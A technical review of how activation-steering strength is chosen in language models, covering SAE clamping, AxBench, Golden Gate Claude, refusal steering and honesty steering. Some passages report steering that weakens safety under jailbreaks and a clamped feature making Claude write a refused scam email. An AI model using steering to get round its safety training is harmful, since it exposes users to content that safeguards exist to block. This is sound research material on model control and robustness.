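Soo and colleagues judged the steered text separately, multiplying a score for the target behaviour by a score for coherence, each between 0 and 1. Averaged over nine targets in the 2B model, their method scored 0.47 and the difference of means scored 0.22. For the target "love", the best displacement was 80, which produced ordinary sentences about crushes and wedding photos but is well inside the range where MMLU scores fell. The comparison is indirect because they ran MMLU with vectors for three other targets, but it suggests that a strength chosen for good short texts can be too high for factual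 questions. The texts were only 33 tokens long and began with "I think", so factual errors had little chance to appear.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, combined both tests by asking models to write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into edits to several SAE features. They tried 14 requests on 171 questions and compared the results with simply putting the request in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence on five-point scales:

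| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

The averages combine very different results for different requests. In the 8B model, accuracy was 61% with steering towards concise answers, which suit exam questions, but 32% with humour and 25% with an educational style. The tests used only one strength, the tool's default. Sprejer and colleagues point out that a lower setting might have preserved more accuracy, and that the default may not be equally strong in the two models.

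Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it with the required tag, and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Some of the 20 percentage points of accuracy lost by the 8B model may therefore come from questions it could still answer correctly but whose answers it didn't tag.

### Why multiple-choice scores can look sound

In the same experiment, multiple-choice accuracy understated the damage to the writing. The steered 8B model's coherence ratings averaged close to 2, which means a response has some recognizable relevant ideas but no overall structure, yet the model still chose the right option 46% of the time. Even responses rated near 1, the bottom of the scale, were correct 30 to 35% of the time. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.3 in both models. A correlation of that size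 leaves most of the variation unexplained, although Sprejer and colleagues take it as evidence that a drop in coherence predicts worse reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions are easier for a damaged model because it may need to produce only one token, the letter of the answer. Many tests compare only the scores of the four answer letters. If steering towards weddings lowers all four scores by the same amount and raises the score of "bride" above them, the test result does not change, even though the model would now write "bride".

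Free text needs hundreds of tokens, and every mistake becomes part of the context for later tokens. As an invented example, suppose that each token has a 1% chance of ruining the text. A one-token answer would then be fine 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer would be fine only 13% of the time.

Some tests also can't reveal lost abilities because the unsteered model already scores too low. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, an unsteered Gemma 2B model scored 29% on MMLU, barely above chance, and 0% on GSM8K, a set of written maths problems, mainly because it did not follow the answer format. None of the five steering methods changed either score by more than a percentage point. These stable scores are weak evidence that steering preserved the model's abilities, although Goyal and Daumé report that steered and unsteered models also performed similarly under more lenient marking.

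### Changes in related behaviour

Ong and colleagues kept almost all their steering within the range where the text stayed intact, so broken text is unlikely to explain most of the side effects they found. The exceptions were three behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, which they steered beyond limits they measured only later. They steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and had another model rate every response on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours they tested showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The largest effect in Gemma 3 4B was a 1.09-point rise in initiative when the target was clearer explanations of policy.

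Random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated coefficient, so the changes depended on the direction of the edit and not just its size. A single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variance. Many of the 22 to 33 side effects are therefore probably parts of that one change rather than separate effects.

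Side effects between two behaviours were not always symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Measures of similarity between two steering vectors, such as cosine similarity, can't predict this difference because they give the same value in both directions. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusals, although checking that this similarity is low is a common precaution.

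Braun and colleagues reached a milder conclusion. They found that steering one property of a summary generally left the others unchanged, although toxicity vectors also made the sentiment more negative. But they measured only four properties, no two of them as closely related as thoroughness and giving examples. How specific an edit appears depends heavily on how many related behaviours the researchers measure.

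### Weaker robustness

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to comply with these harmless requests, and tested whether the models still responded safely to harmful ones. They used five steering methods and tried five coefficients between 0.5 and 4 for each, choosing the one that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones on a validation set.

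On ordinary prompts, steering Llama 3.1 8B with a difference-of-means vector raised its compliance with the alarming but harmless requests from 84% to 92%, while its safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. The researchers then added jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training, before the harmful requests. Under these attacks, the unsteered model's safety score was 0.55 and the steered model's was 0.27.

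Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30. Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak prompt makes the model's activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, which the steering vector pushes towards compliance. The procedure for choosing the coefficient could not guard against this because the validation set contained no jailbreaks. They report results only at the chosen coefficients, so it is unknown whether a smaller one would have kept most of the benefit with less risk.

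Robustness can also fail without an attacker. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose one coefficient per method using English prompts, then used it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows their results for three methods in Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the change in score for English, then the average change for the other four languages, on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR learns a steering direction and adjusts its strength at each token.

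| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

For the difference of means, the same coefficient produced the same gain in the other languages but more than twice the damage. Checking only for the target concept would have missed this. The loss of relevance was greater in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and the loss of fluency was greater for 9.

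### Adding up gains and losses

Yang and colleagues also tried to combine all the damage into a single score. They tested 23 methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including prompting and fine-tuning, and varied the strength where a method allowed. At each strength they measured the target concept and eleven possible side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, social bias, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. They converted each side effect to a fraction of its full scale and averaged these fractions.

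Stronger steering generally increased both the target concept and the average side effect. In the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 and the average side effect by 0.12. Every activation steering method that expressed the target more strongly than the best prompting method also caused more side effects. Sprejer and colleagues likewise found that prompting gave the best overall balance. Steering's advantages in these comparisons are that it can produce stronger effects than prompting and that its strength can be adjusted continuously.

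A serious failure on one measure can still leave the average side effect low. If fluency dropped from perfect to zero while the other ten measures stayed the same, the average would be only 1/11, or 0.09, which is less than the 0.12 for A-PSR. Yang and colleagues found that methods ranked differently on different side effects, so the method with the best average may be a poor choice for a task that depends on one ability.

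Weak steering sometimes improved performance on tasks it was not meant to affect. Soo and colleagues saw MMLU-Pro scores rise slightly at small displacements for three of their four types of vector, and suggested that weak steering might act like helpful random noise. Yang and colleagues tested a similar effect by reversing the steering direction. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, whereas noise should help equally in both directions. This suggests that the steering vectors overlapped with directions that were useful for the other tasks.

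## Setting strength from a feature's observed activations

An SAE feature comes with a ready-made unit for steering strength, namely the highest value it has reached on a large collection of ordinary text. The rule sets the edit as a multiple of that maximum activation:

α = factor × maximum activation

If a feature's highest observed activation is 5, a factor of 1 sets it to 5 and a factor of 10 sets it to 50. The rule gives every feature its own scale, and anyone with the SAE and enough text can measure the maximum without generating steered answers. Choosing the factor is harder, because researchers have reported good results with factors from about 2 to 20, and a factor that works in one model can make another produce gibberish.

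### Adding a feature and clamping it

The simpler way to apply the rule is to add the feature's decoder direction, d, scaled to length 1:

h ← h + αd

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used clamping instead. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction, which is a weighted sum of feature directions, and an error, which is whatever the reconstruction misses. To clamp a feature, they replaced its value z with the target α at every token, left the other features unchanged, and added the error back to the resulting reconstruction.

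Adding the error back matters because the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. If the later layers received only the reconstruction, the model would lose that information at every token, even if no feature were changed.

With the error restored, all the unchanged terms cancel and the procedure reduces to

h ← h + (α − z)d

Clamping therefore adds only the difference between the target and the current value. Suppose the target is 10. On a token where the feature is off, both methods add 10. On a token where the feature is at 4, addition adds 10 but clamping adds 6. If the target is 3, clamping lowers the feature by 1 on that token, so a low clamp can weaken a concept where it occurs naturally.

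On average, fewer than 300 of the SAE's millions of features were active at once in Claude. The two methods should therefore differ mainly on text already about the concept, including text the steered model has just written.

### The factors used on Claude

Templeton and colleagues state their clamps as multiples of each feature's maximum over the SAE's training data. Their examples include:

| Feature | Factor | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
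|---|---|---|
| Internal conflict | 2 | Reveals a word it had claimed to forget |
| Errors in code | 3 | Invents an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Predicts the output as if the bug were not there |
| Addition in code | 5 | Treats a multiplication as an addition |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Describes itself as the bridge |
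| Scam emails | 10 | Writes a scam email it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternates between racist text and self-condemnation |
| AI assistant | −2 | Claims to be a person |

The bridge feature became well known through Golden Gate Claude, a public demo that Anthropic ran for 24 hours in May 2024. The factors in the paper's examples range in size from 2 to 20, though accounts of this work sometimes give the range as 5 to 10 times the maximum. Templeton and colleagues typically experimented with factors between −10 and 10, and found that the strength needed varied by feature. Extreme factors, such as 100 times the maximum in either direction, typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

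They also found that interesting results usually required values outside the feature's observed range. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. On this view, setting a single feature to 10 times its maximum makes up for the missing ones. The steered activation is then off-distribution in two ways, because one feature is far too high and the related features are absent.

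Negative factors don't correspond to any natural value of the feature, because the SAE's encoder never outputs a value below zero. A feature at zero is already off, so clamping it to −5 times its maximum pushes the model's activation in the opposite direction to the feature, and the maximum serves only as a unit for measuring the size of that push.

The table shows selected responses, not success rates. Templeton and colleagues wanted to test whether features cause the behaviour they seem to represent, and say that improving steering was not their main aim. Some of their factors were probably too high for general use. In Anthropic's later study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, test scores fell steeply outside factors of −5 to 5, and Wu and colleagues say that study measured factors in the same unit.

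### AxBench

AxBench tests the rule on many features. Wu and colleagues steered at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with labels written by language models. For each concept, they used ten instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, and generated an answer of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 factors. For clamping, the factors ran from 0.4 to 100.

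GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so the score favours strengths that do moderately well on every rating. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0 rather than their ordinary average of 1.33. Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose the best factor for each concept and the other five to measure the result.

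| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Addition, maximum measured on AxBench text | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Clamping, upwards only | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

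(The four scores printed for clamping average 0.093, so at least one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

Clamping scored about half as high as addition. An "upwards only" version, which never lowers a feature that is already above the target, did no better, so accidental weakening of the concept is not the main problem with clamping.

Wu and colleagues normally took the maximum from Neuronpedia. Measuring it on AxBench's own text instead made little difference, changing the average from 0.165 to 0.152. This doesn't show that the maximum is a good guide to strength, because they then chose the best of 14 factors, which could largely cancel out an error in the maximum. If the maximum were half as large, a factor of 4 would give the same edit that a factor of 2 gave before. Using a fixed factor without a search would leave the error uncorrected.

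As the factor rose, the concept score in the earlier layers rose and then fell, while in the later layers it mostly kept rising. Relevance to the instruction fell for every method. In one sample answer, Gemma 2 9B was steered with a feature for positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences at a factor of 4, and it described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The sentences were grammatical but no longer explained natural selection.

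### An Eiffel Tower feature in Llama

AxBench's low scores are hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude. One attempt to reproduce the demo on an open model steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a layer 15 feature that responds to the Eiffel Tower. The feature's maximum activation was 4.77, so steering at 5 to 10 times the maximum would mean coefficients of about 24 to 48, but coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

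The right coefficient depended on the prompt, even below 20. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

The experimenters then tested a range of coefficients on 50 prompts, using AxBench's three ratings with a different model as the judge. At low coefficients, the model behaved as it did without steering. Over a narrow middle range, it mentioned the tower more often, but relevance and fluency dropped abruptly. At higher values, the mentions disappeared and the output became strings such as the letter E repeated. The best coefficient was about twice the feature's maximum, or roughly half the typical activation norm of about 15 at that layer. These two figures agree only approximately, at 9.5 and 7.5.

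On 400 prompts at the best coefficient, the average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages would be 1.00, but the average of the answers' individual harmonic means was only 0.44. Many answers must have scored zero on at least one rating, so the results were a mixture of successes and failures that the averages don't show. A prompt asking the model to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67.

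Clamping the feature to the same value increased mentions of the tower without reducing relevance or fluency. The experimenters also reduced repetition and improved fluency by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random, and penalizing tokens the model had already used. Wu and colleagues used no repetition penalty because ordinary users rarely use one, so AxBench scores include damage that a change in settings can partly hide.

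Templeton and colleagues' idea about missing companion features suggests that steering several features at once might work better. In the Eiffel Tower experiments, steering two features and then eight, spread across layers 11 to 23, improved only marginally on steering one. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the idea concerns different but related features active together at one layer, whereas most of the extra features represented the same landmark at other layers.

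### Why Llama broke at lower multiples than Claude

A difference in normalisation can't explain the gap. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Claude's activations by a constant before training their SAEs, which changes each feature's maximum and the activation norm by the same proportion. Setting a feature to 10 times its maximum is therefore the same edit before and after rescaling. Normalisation would matter only if someone measured the maximum on rescaled activations and then applied it to the original ones.

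The size of the maximum relative to the activation norm is a better candidate. In Llama, the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum was about 32% of the norm:

| Factor | Coefficient in Llama | Share of the activation norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 32% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 64% |
| 5 | 23.9 | 159% |
| 10 | 47.7 | 318% |

At a factor of 10, the edit's norm was more than three times that of the activation it was added to. For the same factor to produce an edit with half the activation's norm in Claude, the bridge feature's maximum would have to be only 5% of that norm. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company has not disclosed the model's size and left the units off some plots.

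Two facts about Claude's SAEs make a small maximum plausible, although the link is an inference. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs with a penalty on large feature values, which they acknowledge makes the SAEs systematically underestimate the values of active features. If the maximum is underestimated, the same edit looks like a larger multiple of it. Their largest SAE also had 34 million features, so it may have represented the bridge with several features, each with a smaller value than a single feature would have.

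Model size may also contribute. Claude 3 Sonnet is presumably much larger than Llama 8B, and Braun and colleagues found that larger models tolerated more steering. However, they compared models using difference-of-means vectors, and nobody has published a test of Claude's features on a smaller Claude model.

The Claude and Llama results also conflict less than they seem to. The factors in the Claude examples vary tenfold in size, and the smallest, 2, is about the same as the best factor in Llama. The Claude examples needed only a striking answer to one prompt to show that a feature causes a behaviour, whereas the Llama coefficient had to work on average across many unrelated instructions. Claude steered at a factor of 10 might also have scored poorly on a test like that.

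### Why clamping helped in one test and hurt in the other

Model size probably doesn't explain this, because clamping still scored lower than addition in Gemma 9B, which is almost the same size as Llama 8B. Clamping's score roughly doubled from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, while addition's hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale, but the SAEs also differed. For the 2B model, they steered the instruction-tuned version with SAEs trained on the base version, because no others were available. This mismatch would probably hurt clamping more than addition, because addition uses only the decoder direction, while clamping also uses the encoder to read the feature's current value.

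The two experiments may also have measured the current value differently. The clamping formula in the AxBench paper leaves out the encoder's added constant and its cut-off at zero. If the paper's experiments followed it, a feature that was off could still have a current value well above or below zero, and clamping would make an unintended edit on almost every token.

This could account for an odd result that Wu and colleagues did not explain. When they clamped features, small factors raised the concept score and lowered relevance about as much as large ones did. With the usual cut-off, clamping an inactive feature to 0.4 times its maximum is the same as adding that amount, which should do very little.

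The Llama result is puzzling because z is never negative with the usual cut-off, so clamping never adds more than addition does at the same coefficient. The experimenters suggest that clamping may overcome other features that suppress the Eiffel Tower, but it isn't clear why a smaller edit would do that. More simply, clamping may have prevented overshooting once the model had started to write about the tower. Addition would raise a feature already at 4 to about 13, past the point where the text broke down, while clamping would hold it near 9. Since mentions of the tower declined at high coefficients, a smaller edit on tokens where the feature was already active could have led to more mentions.

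Neither comparison is strong enough evidence for recommending one method generally. The Llama test covered only one concept, at a coefficient chosen for addition. AxBench covered 2,000 concepts but used a form of clamping that behaved strangely.

### How much depends on the choice of feature

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench's low scores for SAEs come largely from its features and their labels. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little estimated influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

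They clamped these features at layers 17 and 32 to raw values from 100 to 575, in steps of 25, and chose the best value for each feature. They scored the answers with AxBench's ratings. For several forums, the scores were close to those Wu and colleagues report for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method (about 0.6 in the 9B model), but prompting still did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened the argument by also steering 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels as a comparison group. The results were largely consistent with the low scores in AxBench. The selected features performed better than the random ones even when both groups used the original Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of features mattered separately from the quality of the labels.

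But not every way of selecting features improves steering. When Wu and colleagues chose, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled text, the steering score was 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for the original features. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any topic without a good match. If so, AxBench measures how well a typical labelled feature steers, and Jørgensen and Hansen measure how well some of the best ones do. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was picked from millions, would also be among the best.

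Some of the improvement may also come from easier labels. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting scores rose too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone would not explain why the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed.

Jørgensen and Hansen also attribute the difference to Wu and colleagues using one strength for all features. This appears to be wrong, because the AxBench paper says that Wu and colleagues chose the best factor separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more carefully, testing each strength on 20 instructions instead of 10 and using smaller steps. The AxBench factors for clamping jump from 10 to 20 and then to 40, so a narrow usable range could fall between two of them.

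Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show that steering even a well-chosen feature can make its topic dominate the answer. When they steered a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, using a different set of SAEs from those in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Since two sets of SAEs gave weak results in the same model, some of the difficulty may lie in the model itself, although nobody has tested this directly.

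### The cost of a slightly higher clamp

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much can depend on a small change in the clamp. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They collected the features that were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped the candidates to a raw value of 12, and tested them on 250 questions from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. One feature increased refusals most consistently. Answers usually began to change only when its value exceeded 10, so they studied clamps of 10 and 12:

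| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks | 56% | 43% | 33% |
| MMLU | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K maths problems | 83% | 70% | 36% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased correct refusals by only 5 percentage points, because few unsafe prompts were left to refuse. It lowered MMLU by another 23 points and GSM8K by 34.

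O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a test question, so refusals don't explain the lower test scores. They suggest that the feature is involved in more than refusal. Alternatively, an edit of this size may damage the model in almost any direction, as Soo and colleagues found for four types of vector in Gemma. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

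The clamps of 10 and 12 can't serve as a guide for other models because they are raw feature values, which depend on the scale of the activations and how the SAE was trained. The same is true of the values of 100 to 575 that Jørgensen and Hansen used in Gemma. Dividing by each feature's maximum activation would remove the difference in units, but it wouldn't show the strength at which a further 20% increase starts to halve a test score.

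### What the maximum describes

A maximum is an unstable statistic because it depends on a single token and tends to rise as the dataset grows. Suppose, for example, that a feature's values on active tokens follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The expected maximum is about 9.8 over 10,000 active tokens and 16.7 over 10 million. Multiplying the maximum by 5 would then give an edit of about 49 with the smaller dataset and 84 with the larger one, for the same feature.

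A feature's observed maximum also depends on the type of text used to measure it. Templeton and colleagues measured their maximums on a dataset that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, but they steered Claude in that format. A feature for an AI assistant could plausibly reach much higher values in those conversations than in web text.

The highest values also come from unusual passages. Nearly all the bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the feature's label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features with clear meanings. The match was consistently good at high values and worse at low ones. At its weakest, the transit feature responded to mechanical instructions about which through-holes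 to use for particular parts.

This weakens the inference from steering to meaning. A label based on the strongest examples, followed by a test at 10 times the maximum, covers only the top of the feature's range and beyond, so it does not establish what the feature does at the values it usually takes. Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is reasonable for values close to zero, but it does not show what the feature does at moderate values.

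The problem affects the choice of strength as well as the label. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature's value might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how typical an example is of that concept. If it represents confidence, the maximum could already mean near certainty, and 10 times the maximum would have no clear meaning. If it represents typicality, a factor of 0.3 might suggest landmarks in general instead of a mild interest in the Golden Gate Bridge. A factor of 1 is therefore the highest activation found in one dataset, which need not be the point at which the concept is fully present.

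## Setting strength from the spread of activations along a direction

Setting strength from a maximum activation requires an SAE, but anyone with a steering vector can run text through the model and record each activation's projection onto the vector. Doing this for text with the target behaviour and text without it gives two distributions. Their averages and spreads can serve as units of strength, and some methods use them to calculate a separate edit for each token.

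### The mean gap

When the steering vector is the raw difference of means, α = 1 moves the average activation of text without the behaviour exactly onto the average of text with it. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that, among all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that match the two averages, adding this difference changes the activations least in mean squared distance. This is because any edit that moves the average by a vector δ moves individual activations by a mean squared distance of at least ‖δ‖², with equality only when every activation moves by exactly δ. The proof does not show that matching the averages changes the behaviour enough, or that it does so without degrading the text.

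A steering strength of one mean gap can be too little or too much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also measures its fixed coefficients in mean gaps, and the best values for Llama 3.3 70B were 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion. Steering the same model away from toxicity by one gap cut its win rate against the unsteered model to 37% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following where 50% would mean no loss.

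### Standard deviations

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measured strength in standard deviations. They edited attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, before the heads' outputs reached the residual stream. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then edited the K heads with the most accurate probes:

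x ← x + ασθ

Here x is the head's activation, θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false answers towards true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.

The standard deviation determines how the strength is divided among heads, with a larger push for heads whose projections vary widely, but it does not determine α. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for a particular value, so they ran a sweep. Their score, which rewards answers that are both true and informative, rose and then fell as the strength increased, and they chose 48 heads and α = 15. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5% and cross-entropy on web text from 2.16 to 2.48. Stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but unhelpful.

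A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside the natural range of any head. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate. If the true and false answers had normal distributions of equal width, that accuracy would put their averages about 1.9 standard deviations apart, so the shift was at least eight times that gap. The model probably still worked because each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream. When Li and colleagues edited every head, the best α fell to 5. When they instead chose the same number of individual activation values from across all the heads, α = 15 raised cross-entropy to 4.01. The largest usable shift, in standard deviations, therefore depends on where the edits are made.

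The mean gap divided by the standard deviation is the discriminability index, d′. In the earlier invented example, it is 3 / 1.5 = 2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that those with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that simple measures of separation strongly predicted steerability in several model families, though it tested only difference-of-means steering and did not establish cause. Bas and Novak found no such correlation, perhaps because they averaged trait scores over a range of coefficients that included damaging ones. Even where the correlation holds, measures of separation help to decide which directions are worth steering, but not how far to steer them.

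### Moving each activation to a target

Mean gaps and standard deviations both give every token the same shift. Another option is to choose a target projection t and let the shift vary. For a steering vector of length 1 and a token with projection p, the coefficient is

α = t − p

This is clamping, with a projection in place of an SAE feature's value. A one-sided version leaves tokens above the target alone.

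*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that removing a behaviour by setting its projection to zero assumes, without justification, that zero means the behaviour is absent. In the invented example, text without the concept has an average projection of 1, so a target of zero would overshoot. The paper instead measures projections from a reference activation with a known degree of the behaviour, and reports that this stopped certain models from producing nonsense when steered.

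Setting every edited token's projection to the same target also removes the variation between tokens, which a fixed shift preserves. Neither method reproduces the spread found in text that naturally shows the behaviour.

### Fixed and target steering compared

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares the two approaches on models with a malicious system prompt. The prompt told the model either to hide a failure it had committed or to be dismissive towards someone in distress, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. For each trait, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to responses from 50 scenarios, which gave them a steering direction and a boundary m between good and bad projections. They tested three kinds of edit:

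- Fixed steering adds α mean gaps to every token.
- Target steering moves tokens below m to a projection α standard deviations above the average for good responses.
- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − p) to tokens below m, so α = 1 reflects a token to the same distance above the boundary.

The table shows the best settings for Llama 3.3 70B. A language model rated the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. With a benign system prompt and no steering, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

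| Trait | Method | α | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No steering | – | 24 | 94 | 82 |
| Honesty | Fixed | 4 | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty | Target | 36 | 77 | 87 | 66 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 4 | 62 | 89 | 79 |
| Compassion | No steering | – | 25 | 88 | 82 |
| Compassion | Fixed | 2 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion | Target | 24 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 3 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

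Fixed and target steering restored the traits about equally well. The researchers chose the settings from the same sweep that produced the trait scores, but honesty also rose on MASK, a separate benchmark, from 54% without steering to 77% with fixed, 81% with target and 76% with mirror steering.

Target steering towards honesty lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points because much ordinary text projects near or below the honesty boundary in that model. The boundary came from honest and dishonest reports about failures, and exam questions are neither, so the method edited many tokens that needed no correction. The same method lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by less than one point.

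The three methods also moved the activations by very different amounts. Under fixed steering, the average projection rose with α. In Qwen, it reached about 50 standard deviations above the average for honest responses and about 100 above the average for compassionate ones. With target and mirror steering, it rose to only about 15 standard deviations for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion. The total length of the edit also grew with α under fixed steering but stayed fairly flat under the other two.

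The researchers also used cross-entropy to measure how surprising the first 50 tokens of each steered response were to the unsteered model when it had the benign prompt. In Llama, cross-entropy was lowest near the best setting for target steering, mirror steering and fixed steering towards compassion, but it rose at high coefficients for fixed steering towards honesty. In Qwen, target and mirror steering never brought it close to that of the model's own benign responses.

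Response length was a less consistent sign of trouble. Fixed steering towards compassion lengthened Llama's responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once α reached 4, but with target and mirror steering they were no longer than the benign model's. Steering towards honesty hardly changed the length of Llama's responses, and fixed steering did not lengthen Qwen's.

Targets of 24 and 36 standard deviations above the average are less extreme than they sound, because the standard deviations come from projections averaged over whole responses, which vary much less than those of single tokens. If a response had 300 independent tokens, the standard deviation of its average would be about 1/17 of the standard deviation for a single token, so 36 response-level standard deviations would equal about 2 token-level ones. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true equivalent is more than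 2. Even so, applying the value of 36 to token-level standard deviations would make the steering far too strong.

### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided target to keep chat models in character. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activation during full role-play from the average when the model answered as itself. A low projection on this axis suggests that the model has drifted into another persona.

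Activation capping raises any projection below a threshold τ to τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If p is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If p is below τ, the edit adds τ − p along v, so the method sets a floor on p, despite its name.

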